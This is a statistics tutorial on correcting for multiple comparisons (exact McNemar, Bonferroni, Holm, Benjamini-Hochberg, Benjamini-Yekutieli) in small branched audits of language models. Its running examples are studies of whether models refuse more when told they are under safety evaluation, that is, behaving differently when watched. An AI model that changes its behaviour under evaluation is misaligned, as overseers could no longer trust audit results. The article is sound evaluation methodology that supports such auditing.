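# Correcting for multiple comparisons across the branches of small language model audits

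## Prompt pairs, branches and the tests run on them

In a behavioural audit, an auditor sends a language model written requests (prompts), records the answers and looks for unwanted behaviour. Many audits test whether a single feature of the prompt changes the answers when it should not. For example, a patient's name should not change the medical advice, and a note that the conversation is a safety test should not change what the model refuses to do. To isolate such a feature, auditors write pairs of prompts that differ only in that feature and compare the answers.

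An effect may appear only on some topics or in one language, so auditors often split the material and run a separate statistical test on each part. Each additional test increases the risk that chance alone will produce an apparent finding, which statisticians call the problem of multiple comparisons. The usual corrections reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence from every part, which is hard to get in a small audit, where a part may hold a dozen prompt pairs.

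### Pairs and branches

A *prompt pair* is two prompts that differ only in the feature under audit. *Compared to What?* (2026) lists several benchmarks from 2018 to 2021, among them WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs, whose prompts differ only in demographic attributes, and notes their tacit assumption that any difference between the answers comes from the attribute. This assumption is unreliable because models also change their answers when someone rewords a prompt without altering its meaning. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) starts from the fact that a model samples its output at random, so two answers to the same prompt may differ. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence, and the auditor needs a number of pairs and a way to judge whether the changes across them form a pattern.

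A *branch* is a part of an audit that has its own prompt pairs and its own test. The term is not standard, and papers also use "condition", "category", "subgroup" or "cell". For instance, *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) uses "language–category cells".

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly branches accumulate in an audit. It tests whether models refuse more requests when a note announces a test, and whether this holds outside English. The audit used 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests, each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Each version of a request was run five times, with a different short text, or cue, in front of it each time. The plainest cue reads only "You are a helpful AI assistant." The most explicit one adds that the conversation is a formal safety evaluation and that a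 red-team review is scoring the answers (a red team is a group that tries to make a system misbehave). Another cue mentions logging for service quality, a fourth mentions logging and review by a safety team, and the last gives the evaluation message as a machine-style tag. Four models answered everything, giving 47,880 responses. A fifth model labelled each response as a refusal or not, without seeing the cue or the name of the model that had answered.

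Garg and colleagues tested four models in six languages, which gives 24 branches. In each branch they compared the most explicit cue with the plain one, once on harmful requests and once on harmless ones, and compared the two logging cues on harmful requests, for a total of 72 tests on pairs of cues. They also ran 48 tests comparing all five cues at once and a set of regressions. On harmful requests, the explicit cue raised refusal in all 24 branches, by an average of 13.8 percentage points. On harmless requests, the average rise was only 3.9 points, and the results for individual branches are much harder to interpret.

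### Why branches are small

The Indic-language study had about 200 prompts in every branch because Garg and colleagues could draw on existing collections and machine translation. If no existing collection covers an auditor's question, the auditor has to write the prompt pairs, check them and find a person or tool to label the answers.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), which also studied whether models behave differently under evaluation, shows how much work prompt pairs involve. Its pilot used 20 requests, each in two wordings. For each pair, a checker must decide whether both wordings have the same intent and difficulty, call for the same decision to comply or refuse, and would release the same content. The full plan gives this task to three human annotators, but in the pilot a language model did it. Each wording appeared in three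 framings, with seven answers to each, which gave 840 answers to label per model under test. The labels also depended on which model judged the answers. A second judge model, using a somewhat different notion of harm, agreed moderately with the first on one of the tested models and less often than chance on another.

Companies with far larger budgets automate most of this and still end up with few prompts per topic. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, covering 150 topics, or about nine pairs per topic. Working at that scale would have been "prohibitively labor-intensive" with the earlier manual method. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, or about five per topic. Both companies report headline figures averaged over topics, and the totals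 are ample for that, but nine pairs or five questions are few for judging a single topic.

Crossing categories also multiplies the number of branches. Six languages and four user groups make 24 branches, and even at 12 pairs per branch the auditor must write and check 288 pairs and label 576 answers. A fifth user group would add 72 pairs. To limit this work, most auditors would rather use fewer pairs per branch than drop a language.

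### From changed answers to a p-value

Suppose the audit tests for refusal, so each response is marked yes or no. If the model refuses both prompts in a pair, or neither, the pair shows no change. If it refuses one and answers the other, the pair is *discordant*.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the feature has no effect. In the version of Garg and colleagues, it holds that one model in one language is equally likely to refuse under both cues. This has a convenient consequence. Write $r$ for the probability that the model refuses both prompts of a pair, $a$ for the probability that it refuses only the prompt with the feature, and $b$ for the probability that it refuses only the prompt without it. The refusal rate with the feature is $r + a$, and without it $r + b$. The two rates are equal exactly when $a = b$. The double refusals drop out, and a discordant pair is as likely to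 go one way as the other:

$$\frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The *direction share* is the fraction of discordant pairs that change in the suspected direction. If the feature has no effect, this share should be near one half.

The null hypothesis allows any number of changed answers. A model that reacts to every rewording will produce many discordant pairs, but they count against the null hypothesis only if more of the changes go in one direction than the other.

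Under the null hypothesis, then, $d$ discordant pairs behave like $d$ tosses of a fair coin, provided that the pairs are independent of one another. The probability of exactly $i$ heads in $d$ tosses is $\binom{d}{i}/2^d$, where $\binom{d}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ tosses out of $d$. Let $m$ be the smaller of the two counts in the split. Adding up all splits at least as uneven as the one at hand, in either direction, gives

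$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{d}{i}\frac{1}{2^d}\right)$$

The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided by including equally uneven splits in the other direction, which an auditor would also want to report. The cap at 1 matters only for even or nearly even splits. This is the exact McNemar test, which is the same as a sign test on the discordant pairs.

The result $p$ is a *p-value*, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the auditor's if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Before looking at the data, the auditor chooses a *significance level*, conventionally 0.05, then rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below that level. Rejecting it when the feature has no effect is a false alarm, and the risk of a false alarm in a single test is at most the significance level.

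A test can also miss an effect that exists. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size, and it rises with the number of pairs and the size of the effect. Burnat and Davidson used their pilot to forecast how much data they would need for a power of 80% at the 0.05 level. They would need 103 paired trials to detect a difference of 11.8 percentage points in refusal rate between two framings, and 884 to detect a difference of 4.3 points, although the share of discordant outcomes was about the same (18% and 21%). They set a target of 480 requests for the full study, 24 times as many as in the pilot.

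### An invented audit with eight branches

The following data are invented. An auditor suspects that a model refuses harmless requests more often when a note announces a safety test. The auditor picks eight topics, A to H, and writes 12 prompt pairs for each. Both prompts in a pair contain the same request, but only one includes the note. Each topic is a branch with its own test.

| Branch | Pairs without change | Refused only with the note | Refused only without the note | Direction share | Two-sided exact p-value |
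|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0039 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.070 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.344 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.219 |
| E | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| F | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| G | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| H | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

The p-value for branch A is easy to calculate by hand. Nine coin tosses have $2^9 = 512$ equally likely sequences. The two most uneven are all heads and all tails, so the p-value is 2/512, or 0.0039.

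Branch B has eight discordant pairs, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible sequences. A 7–1 split can arise in eight ways, because the single exception can fall on any of the eight tosses, and an 8–0 split in one. That makes nine sequences leaning towards refusal with the note and nine leaning the other way, so the p-value is 18/256, or 0.070. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about once in 14 sets of eight tosses, so seven changes out of eight in the suspected direction are weaker evidence than they may look.

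With counts this small, using the exact McNemar test can change the result. Textbooks also give a shortcut, which divides the squared difference of the two counts by their sum and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. For branch B the shortcut gives $(7-1)^2/8 = 4.5$ and a p-value of about 0.034, so branch B would pass as significant, but the approximation needs larger counts. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares three prompts on the same documents, uses the exact test because several of its discordant counts are small.

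When there are few discordant pairs, a change in one of them can also change the p-value a lot. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with two methods on 20 problems. One method succeeds on eight problems where the other fails, and fails on one where the other succeeds. The 11 problems on which the methods agree don't enter the calculation. The formula gives 20/512, or 0.039, for this 8–1 split. That is ten times the p-value of branch A, which also has nine discordant pairs and differs only in the direction of one.

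Real audits produce splits like those in the table. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which uses 18 to 20 items per comparison, Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed items under one prompt and 18 of 20 under another. The discordant split was 4–1 and the p-value 0.38, as in branch E. The splits 9–0, 7–3, 5–1, 4–1 and 2–1 all occur in the results of Garg and colleagues, even though their branches have 199 or 200 prompts each. A branch with many prompts can still have few discordant pairs if the model labels nearly all of them the same way with and without the cue. With Sarvam-M, an Indian model, the explicit cue changed the label of only three of the 200 harmless English requests.

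### Eight tests, one small p-value

Suppose now that the note has no effect on any topic. A single test at the 0.05 level then avoids a false alarm with a probability of at least 0.95. If eight tests are independent of one another, the probability that all of them avoid it may be as low as $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. The auditor thus runs a risk of up to

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

of at least one false alarm. Rauba and colleagues give the general form, $1-(1-\alpha)^m$ for $m$ tests at level $\alpha$ (here $m$ is the number of tests, not the smaller count of a split). For the 24 branches of the Indic-language study it comes to 71%.

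These figures are upper bounds. An exact test on few discordant pairs usually has a false alarm risk below its nominal level, because its p-value can take only a few values and none may lie close to 0.05. With five or fewer discordant pairs, the p-value cannot be as low as 0.05. For the discordant counts in the table, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10%, which is still twice the 5% the auditor intended, and it rises towards the upper bound as the branches get larger.

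Published audits handle multiple comparisons in different ways. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports uncorrected p-values and calls the comparisons exploratory. Garg and colleagues apply the Holm procedure, which raises each p-value according to the number of tests, to each group of 24 tests. The correction makes a large difference where effects are modest. In their comparison of the two logging cues, it reduced the number of significant branches from 11 of 24 to four.

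Their results also include a real counterpart to branch A. When Gemma-3-27B received harmless requests in Bengali, the explicit cue turned nine answers into refusals and no refusals into answers. Taken alone, this 9–0 split has the same p-value as branch A, 0.0039. After correction over 24 tests, the p-value rises to 0.082 and the result is no longer significant.

In the invented study, topic A has the same split and is the only one of the eight branches with a p-value below 0.05. The note may really change the model's behaviour on topic A, or topic A may just have the most uneven of eight splits produced by chance.

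## Family-wise error rate and false discovery rate

Some corrections for multiple comparisons limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of any false alarm in the audit. Others limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The second kind is more lenient, which makes it attractive when prompt pairs are scarce. In the invented audit, however, the leading procedures of both kinds keep only branch A and give it the same corrected p-value, because the extra leniency doesn't lower the corrected p-value of a branch that stands out by itself.

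### Two error rates

A *family* is the set of tests that an auditor corrects together, in this case the tests on topics A to H. Let $R$ be the number of null hypotheses that the auditor rejects and $V$ the number of those rejections that are false alarms. The auditor knows $R$ but not $V$. The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false alarm:

$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1)$$

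A procedure controls the FWER at 0.05 if the probability of at least one false rejection is at most 0.05, regardless of which or how many branches have real effects. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, argues for this demanding standard because researchers want to safely claim a rejection as a discovery.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that researchers often need less than this. Their *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among the rejections:

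$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

The expectation $E$ averages over imagined repetitions of the whole audit. The maximum in the denominator only prevents a division by zero, so an audit without rejections counts as having a share of zero.

The FDR can never exceed the FWER. In an audit without a false alarm the share is zero, and in an audit with at least one it is at most 1, so its average is at most $P(V \ge 1)$. If the note has no effect on any topic, every rejection is a false alarm, $V$ equals $R$, and the share is exactly 1 whenever the auditor rejects anything. Then

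$$\text{FDR} = P(R \ge 1) = P(V \ge 1) = \text{FWER}$$

The two rates differ once there are real effects to find. If an audit always detects three real effects and adds a single false alarm in one repetition out of five, its FWER is 20%. Its FDR is only 5%, because the false alarm is one of four findings in those repetitions and absent in the rest.

The choice between the FWER and the FDR depends on how an audit's findings will be used. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend the FDR for screening, where a second round of tests will examine every lead and a few false ones only add work. They also recommend it for comparing two treatments in many subgroups of patients, which resemble the branches of an audit. They consider the FWER important where one error is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong, for example when researchers choose a single treatment from those that beat the standard. Listing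 topics for further testing is screening. Publicly claiming that a model misbehaves on one named topic is closer to choosing a single treatment, because a false positive would make the whole claim false.

A 5% FDR limit applies to the average share of false findings across all audits, counting the share as zero when an audit rejects nothing. Benjamini and Hochberg considered averaging only over studies that reject something, but showed that no procedure can control that average, because it always equals 1 when there are no real effects. An audit with no real effects will still reject something up to 5% of the time, and all its findings will then be false. Neither the FDR nor the family-wise error rate gives the probability that a particular surviving branch is a false alarm.

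### Bonferroni and Holm

The *Bonferroni procedure* controls the FWER in two steps:

1. Divide the significance level by the number of tests. For eight tests at the 0.05 level, this gives 0.05/8 = 0.00625.
2. Reject the null hypothesis in every branch whose p-value is at or below the result.

Branch A passes with a p-value of 0.0039, and branch B fails by a wide margin with 0.070. The procedure relies on Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If eight tests each have at most a 0.00625 risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one false positive among them is at most 0.05.

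An auditor can multiply each p-value by eight and compare the product with 0.05, rather than dividing the significance level. The product, capped at 1, is called an *adjusted p-value*. It is 0.031 for branch A and 0.56 for branch B.

The *Holm procedure* also controls the FWER but relaxes the threshold after each rejection. For $m$ tests at level $\alpha$:

1. Order the p-values from smallest to largest.
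2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/m$. If it is larger, stop and reject nothing.
3. Otherwise reject that branch and compare the next p-value with $\alpha/(m-1)$, the one after it with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That branch and all later ones remain unrejected.

In the example, branch A passes the first threshold of 0.00625. Branch B fails the second threshold of 0.05/7 = 0.0071, so the procedure stops and only A's result is significant.

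Holm proved that the risk of a false alarm stays within $\alpha$ even though the procedure relaxes the threshold. Let $m_0$ be the number of branches without a real effect. By Boole's inequality, the chance that any of their p-values is at or below $\alpha/m_0$ is at most $\alpha$. If none is, then when the procedure reaches the first of these branches, it has rejected at most $m - m_0$ null hypotheses, all for branches with real effects. The threshold is therefore no higher than $\alpha/m_0$. The branch's p-value is above it, so the procedure stops without raising a false alarm.

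Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, suspected that public health researchers had neglected the Holm procedure because it was described in terms of rejections rather than p-values, so they presented it as an adjustment to p-values. The procedure multiplies the smallest p-value by $m$, the next by $m-1$ and so on, and raises any branch's adjusted value that is lower than the previous branch's to match it, which can produce ties. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, applied the Holm procedure to all 36 pairwise comparisons of nine models on a public test of knowledge. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, and all three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, although the gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points.

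The Holm procedure rejects every branch that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, under the same assumptions, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni. *Adjusted p-values for simultaneous inference* calls the Holm procedure and similar refinements much more powerful than the original Bonferroni procedure, but Holm expects a small gain when nearly all null hypotheses are close to true. His example of a larger gain has ten tests, four with very strong effects, two with moderate effects and four with none. The chance of detecting both moderate effects rises from 44% to 57%, because the procedure detects the strong effects first and then corrects for fewer tests.

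Small audits rarely have several strong effects whose rejection would loosen Holm's threshold for the others. With 12 prompt pairs per branch, only an 11–1 split of the discordant pairs gives a p-value (0.0063) between Holm's first two thresholds. Holm and Bonferroni can also give the same results in larger evaluations. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions. Of the 15 pairwise differences, five were significant without correction and three remained significant with either Bonferroni or Holm.

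### Benjamini-Hochberg and Benjamini-Yekutieli

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (BH) controls the FDR. Its thresholds rise in equal steps, and it works through them from the largest p-value downwards:

1. Order the p-values from smallest to largest and give them the ranks 1 to $m$.
2. Give rank $i$ the threshold $i\alpha/m$. For eight tests at the 0.05 level, the thresholds are 0.00625, 0.0125, 0.01875 and so on up to 0.05.
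3. Start with the largest p-value and move down the ranks until one is at or below its threshold.
4. Reject that branch and every branch with a smaller p-value. If no p-value meets its threshold, reject nothing.

In the invented audit, the search starts with branches G and H, which both have p-values of 1, above their thresholds of 0.05 and 0.044. It then checks F, E, C and D, whose p-values also exceed their thresholds. Branch B, at rank 2, has a p-value of 0.070, above its threshold of 0.0125. Only branch A, at rank 1, meets its threshold.

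To get adjusted p-values, the auditor first multiplies the p-value at rank $i$ by $m/i$. A branch's adjusted p-value is the smallest product among that branch and all branches with larger p-values. Branch C, for instance, has a product of 0.69, but its adjusted p-value is 0.60, the product for branch E.

For independent tests, Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the FDR is at most $\alpha m_0/m$, which is below $\alpha$ whenever some branches have real effects. The FWER can be much higher. Suppose that four of the eight topics have effects so strong that their p-values are practically zero, and that the other four have no effect and independent p-values that can take any value between 0 and 1. BH rejects the four real effects, so the smallest of the remaining p-values faces the threshold for rank 5, which is 0.031. The chance that at least one of the four falls below it is

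$$1 - (1 - 0.03125)^4 \approx 0.12$$

The FDR here is 2.5%, while the chance of at least one false alarm is 12%. The Holm procedure would set the corresponding threshold at 0.05/4 = 0.0125 and keep that chance just under 5%.

The *Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* (BY) is a stricter version of BH for tests that depend on each other in unknown ways. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, add one calculation:

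1. Add up the fractions $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/m$. For eight tests the sum is 2.72.
2. Divide the significance level by this sum.
3. Run BH at the reduced level.

The threshold at rank 1 falls from 0.00625 to 0.0023. Branch A misses it, and no branch remains significant. To pass this threshold on its own, a branch whose discordant pairs all point the same way needs ten of them (p = 0.0020), and branch A has nine.

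The table gives the adjusted p-values under all four procedures, with the branches in order of their p-values.

| Branch | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BH | BY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0039 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.085 |
| B | 0.070 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| D | 0.219 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| C | 0.344 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| E | 0.375 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| F | 0.625 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
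| G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Why BH gives no help to a lone branch

Bonferroni, Holm and BH all give branch A an adjusted p-value of 0.031. They must agree whenever BH rejects exactly one branch. BH rejects as many branches as the highest rank at which a p-value meets its threshold. If it rejects one, that rank is 1, so the smallest p-value satisfies

$$p_{(1)} \le \frac{1 \cdot \alpha}{m} = \frac{\alpha}{m}$$

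This is the Bonferroni threshold and also Holm's first threshold, so the branch also passes both of those corrections. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that the last comparison in their procedure is a pure Bonferroni comparison.

BH can reject a branch that Bonferroni doesn't only when BH rejects at least two branches. If only one branch survives BH, it would also have survived Bonferroni, so readers need not suspect that the more lenient correction produced the result.

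Changing one answer in the invented audit shows the difference. If the one pair in branch B that went against the suspected direction had gone with it, the split would be 8–0 instead of 7–1, and the p-value would be 2/256, or 0.0078. BH would compare this with 0.0125 and keep both A and B, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.031. The Holm procedure would compare it with 0.0071 and keep only A, since B's Holm-adjusted p-value would be 0.055, just above the 0.05 cutoff.

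Under BH, whether a branch is significant depends partly on the p-values of the other branches. If A and B both had 8–0 splits, neither would reach the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00625, but BH would reject both null hypotheses, because the p-value at rank 2 meets the threshold of 0.0125 and BH then rejects rank 1 as well. If branch B had a 7–1 split instead, branch A would no longer be significant, even though the results for topic A had not changed. This is reasonable for a procedure that limits the share of errors in a list, but an auditor who intends to discuss topic A by itself should know that its significance depends partly on topic B.

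In a medical example from Benjamini and Hochberg, a trial with 421 heart attack patients compared two clot-dissolving treatments on 15 outcomes. Its conclusion stressed lower mortality, which had a p-value of 0.0095. This fails the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. But three other outcomes had smaller p-values, so mortality ranks fourth and passes the BH threshold for that rank, 0.013. If mortality had been the only outcome with a small p-value, it would have failed under BH as well.

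In the audit by Garg and colleagues, the Holm procedure raised the p-value for the harmless Bengali requests from 0.0039 to 0.082. The multiplier was 21, so this p-value must have been the fourth smallest of the 24 branches. BH would multiply it by only 24/4 = 6, giving an adjusted p-value of at most 0.023, and the Bengali result would count as significant. Whether this branch is a finding therefore depends on which error rate the auditor chose to control.

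### When the branches are not independent

Boole's inequality holds for any events, so Bonferroni and Holm need no assumption about how the tests depend on each other. Each p-value only has to be valid by itself. BH needs stronger assumptions, and its 1995 proof covers independent tests whose p-values can take any value between 0 and 1. An exact test on a few discordant pairs can produce only a few distinct p-values. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the proof to such tests. Because exact tests are conservative, the FDR can only be lower than the original bound, and corrections built for discrete tests try to recover some of the lost power.

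Benjamini and Yekutieli also proved that BH remains valid under a certain kind of positive dependence. Roughly, if the test statistic of a branch without an effect comes out higher, this must never make it less likely that the other statistics are high. Formally, let $X$ be the list of all the test statistics and $X_i$ the statistic of a branch without an effect. For every set $D$ that contains, along with any list of values, all lists with equal or higher values,

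$$P(X \in D \mid X_i = x)$$

must not decrease as $x$ grows. One way to meet the condition is a single hidden factor that pushes all results in the same direction, provided that the results are independent once the factor is fixed.

Benjamini and Yekutieli note that comparisons of two treatments in separate subgroups of patients are independent as long as the analysis pools nothing across subgroups. The invented audit has this form if the auditor wrote new requests for every topic, since each branch then has its own prompts and answers. Many audits reuse material instead. An audit of several languages may translate the same requests into each language, and an audit of user groups may insert different names into the same templates. An unusually worded template can then shift the results of every branch that uses it. The tests also become dependent if the auditor compares several user groups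 with one neutral version of each prompt. The answers to the neutral prompts enter every test, so if the model happened to refuse few of those prompts, all the groups will look worse.

This kind of sharing tends to make tests agree, which lowers the chance of at least one false alarm. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and compared all six pairs. Without correction, at least one false alarm occurred in 19.2% of the simulated evaluations, compared with up to 26.5% if the tests had been independent. Bonferroni lowered the rate to 4.2%. Ignoring the correlation made Bonferroni slightly stricter than necessary, but it remained valid.

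BH's guarantee also depends on whether the tests are one-sided or two-sided. The positive results of Benjamini and Yekutieli apply most easily to one-sided tests, which look for a change in one direction only. The 2001 paper left partly open how far these results extend to two-sided tests, such as the exact McNemar test in the example, so its theorems alone don't guarantee that BH controls the FDR in a two-sided audit with shared templates. BY does guarantee control, but it is much stricter because its divisor covers every form of dependence and grows with the number of tests, from 2.72 for eight tests to 3.78 for the 24 branches of the Indic-language audit.

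In a small audit, the Holm procedure is usually better protection against unknown dependence than BY. Holm keeps the FWER below 5% under any dependence, and since the FDR never exceeds the FWER, it keeps the FDR below 5% as well. Branch A remains significant under Holm but not under BY. With eight tests, BY can reject more null hypotheses than Holm only if it rejects at least three.

### Two studies in which the choice mattered

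Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) report BH and Holm results side by side in *Talent or Luck?*. They asked three language models why a person had succeeded or failed, and offered effort, ability, task difficulty and luck as explanations. They varied the person's name, gender, nationality, race or religion but kept the story the same. For each group and type of situation, they took the probability the model gave to effort and ability, subtracted the probability it gave to difficulty and luck, and tested whether the average difference was zero. Fifteen nationalities, two genders, ten types of situation and two outcomes make 600 tests for a single model.

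For Aya-Expanse-8B, 478 of these 600 tests were significant without correction, 472 after BH and 372 after Holm. Across all models and groupings in the study, 2,412 of the 2,940 tests were significant without correction. BH removed 21 of these significant results, and Holm removed 397, about one in six.

BH has little effect here because most of the p-values are small. With 472 rejections among 600 tests, its threshold is 0.039, close to the uncorrected 0.05. The Holm procedure, after 372 rejections, still requires a p-value of about 0.0002. The large number of rejections also follows from the null hypothesis, which is that a model favours neither kind of explanation for a given group. A model that credits everyone's success to effort will violate this hypothesis for every group, even if it treats all groups the same. An auditor who tests for differences between matched prompts can't expect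 four out of five tests to be significant, so the BH threshold will be lower.

Raj and colleagues base their claims mainly on BH and use Holm as a stricter check. Their design inserts different identities into the same 400 templates, so the tests are probably dependent. BY controls the false discovery rate under any dependence, but with 600 tests it would divide the BH thresholds by almost seven.

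In *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), the choice of correction determines whether an entire group of results is significant. ProactBench measures whether chat models offer useful help that the user hasn't asked for. One of its three measures, Recovery, covers the moment when the user has signalled that the task is done and the model could still add something specific and useful. Harfi and colleagues tested 16 models and correlated each measure with six established benchmarks. They corrected for all 36 pairwise correlations among the nine sets of scores together.

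| Correlations | Tests | Uncorrected | BH | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36 | 33 | 33 | 26 |
| Recovery with the six benchmarks | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

BH rejected 33 hypotheses, so the p-values of the three disputed correlations are at most 0.046. They are above 0.005 because the Holm procedure stopped at that threshold. With 16 models, these p-values correspond to correlations between about 0.50 and 0.65. These correlations are substantial, but 16 models are too few to establish them under Holm's stricter standard.

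Harfi and colleagues want to show that Recovery captures something existing benchmarks miss, and their main text cites the Holm result in support. A strict correction usually makes a researcher's claim harder to support. Here it makes the claim easier to support, because the Holm procedure raises the bar for calling a correlation significant and the researchers are arguing that the correlation is weak or absent. But a correlation that loses its significance after correction may still be real. A direct comparison in the same paper supports the claim better. The established benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.83 on average and with Recovery at 0.51, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.08 to 0.57. These data suggest that the benchmarks are less closely related to Recovery than to each other, but not that they are unrelated to it.

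## What a handful of prompt pairs can show

A correction lowers the p-value each branch must reach, and a small branch may be unable to reach it. In the invented audit, six of the eight branches had too few discordant pairs to pass the Bonferroni procedure, whichever way their answers had changed. The other two could pass, but only with splits that often don't occur even when the effect is strong. Some less familiar corrections account for the small counts and recover part of the lost statistical power.

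### The smallest p-value a branch can reach

The exact McNemar test gives its smallest p-value when all discordant pairs change in the same direction. With $d$ discordant pairs, only two of the $2^d$ equally likely sequences are completely one-sided, so the *minimum attainable p-value* is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^d} = 2^{1-d}$$

Each further discordant pair halves the smallest possible p-value. The table below shows the consequences at the 0.05 level. The third column gives the largest number of tests at which a completely one-sided branch still passes Bonferroni. The last column assumes eight branches with $d$ discordant pairs each, and gives the number that must be completely one-sided for BH to reject them.

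| Discordant pairs | Minimum attainable p-value | Most tests under Bonferroni | One-sided branches needed under BH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | none | never enough |
| 4 | 0.125 | none | never enough |
| 5 | 0.0625 | none | never enough |
| 6 | 0.031 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 25 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.00098 | 51 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.00049 | 102 | 1 |
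| 13 | 0.00024 | 204 | 1 |

Branches E to H have between three and five discordant pairs each, too few to reach 0.05 even without a correction. Branch D has six, so it could have been significant as the only test in an audit, but not as one of eight. Branch B has eight, and its smallest possible p-value, 0.0078, is just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00625. Only A and C had enough pairs to pass, and C's split of 7–3 was too even. The lack of a significant result in branch H is therefore no evidence that the note leaves the model's behaviour on topic H unchanged.

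Even a branch with many prompts can be unable to produce a low p-value if few labels change. Sarvam-M's branch of harmless English requests had only three changed labels among 200, so its p-value could not have been below 0.25.

BH can help if several branches show an effect, but when the branches are very small, many of them must show one. Suppose each of the eight branches has six discordant pairs. A 6–0 split gives a p-value of 0.03125, which equals the BH threshold for rank 5, and a 5–1 split gives 0.22, which is above every threshold. BH therefore rejects nothing unless at least five of the eight branches split 6–0. If only four do, the auditor reports no significant branch, even though each of those four has six changed answers, all in the same direction.

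### Power by number of discordant pairs

Suppose the true direction share in a branch is 0.9, meaning that on average nine out of ten changed answers go in the suspected direction. The auditor tests eight branches, each at the Bonferroni level of 0.00625.

With nine discordant pairs, only a completely one-sided split passes. The chance that all nine pairs change in the suspected direction is $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$, so the power is 39%. With 12 discordant pairs, one might expect the test to tolerate an exception, meaning a pair that changes in the other direction. But an 11–1 split has a p-value of 0.0063, just above the threshold. All 12 pairs must agree, and the power falls to $0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$. With 13 pairs, a 12–1 split has a p-value of 0.0034 and passes, so the power jumps to

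$$0.9^{13} + 13 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{12} \approx 0.62$$

The next table extends the calculation to other counts and weaker effects. The false alarm risk is the probability that the branch passes if the feature has no effect.

| Discordant pairs | Exceptions allowed | False alarm risk | Power, share 0.9 | Power, share 0.8 | Power, share 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | cannot pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
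| 9 | 0 | 0.0039 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 13 | 1 | 0.0034 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.0042 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.0026 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 7 | 0.0052 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.28 |

Power falls from nine to 12 discordant pairs because the test becomes stricter, even though the data are no less informative. The auditor allows a false-positive risk of 0.00625 per branch. The test's actual risk is more than half of this limit with nine pairs, but less than a tenth of it with 12, because no attainable p-value for 12 pairs lies just below the threshold.

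An auditor who can still write more prompt pairs can avoid the unfavourable counts by adding pairs until a branch has, say, 13 or 16 discordant ones. This is legitimate as long as the decision to stop depends only on how many pairs are discordant, because the direction of each change is then still a fair coin toss under the null hypothesis. Stopping because the split looks favourable would invalidate the test.

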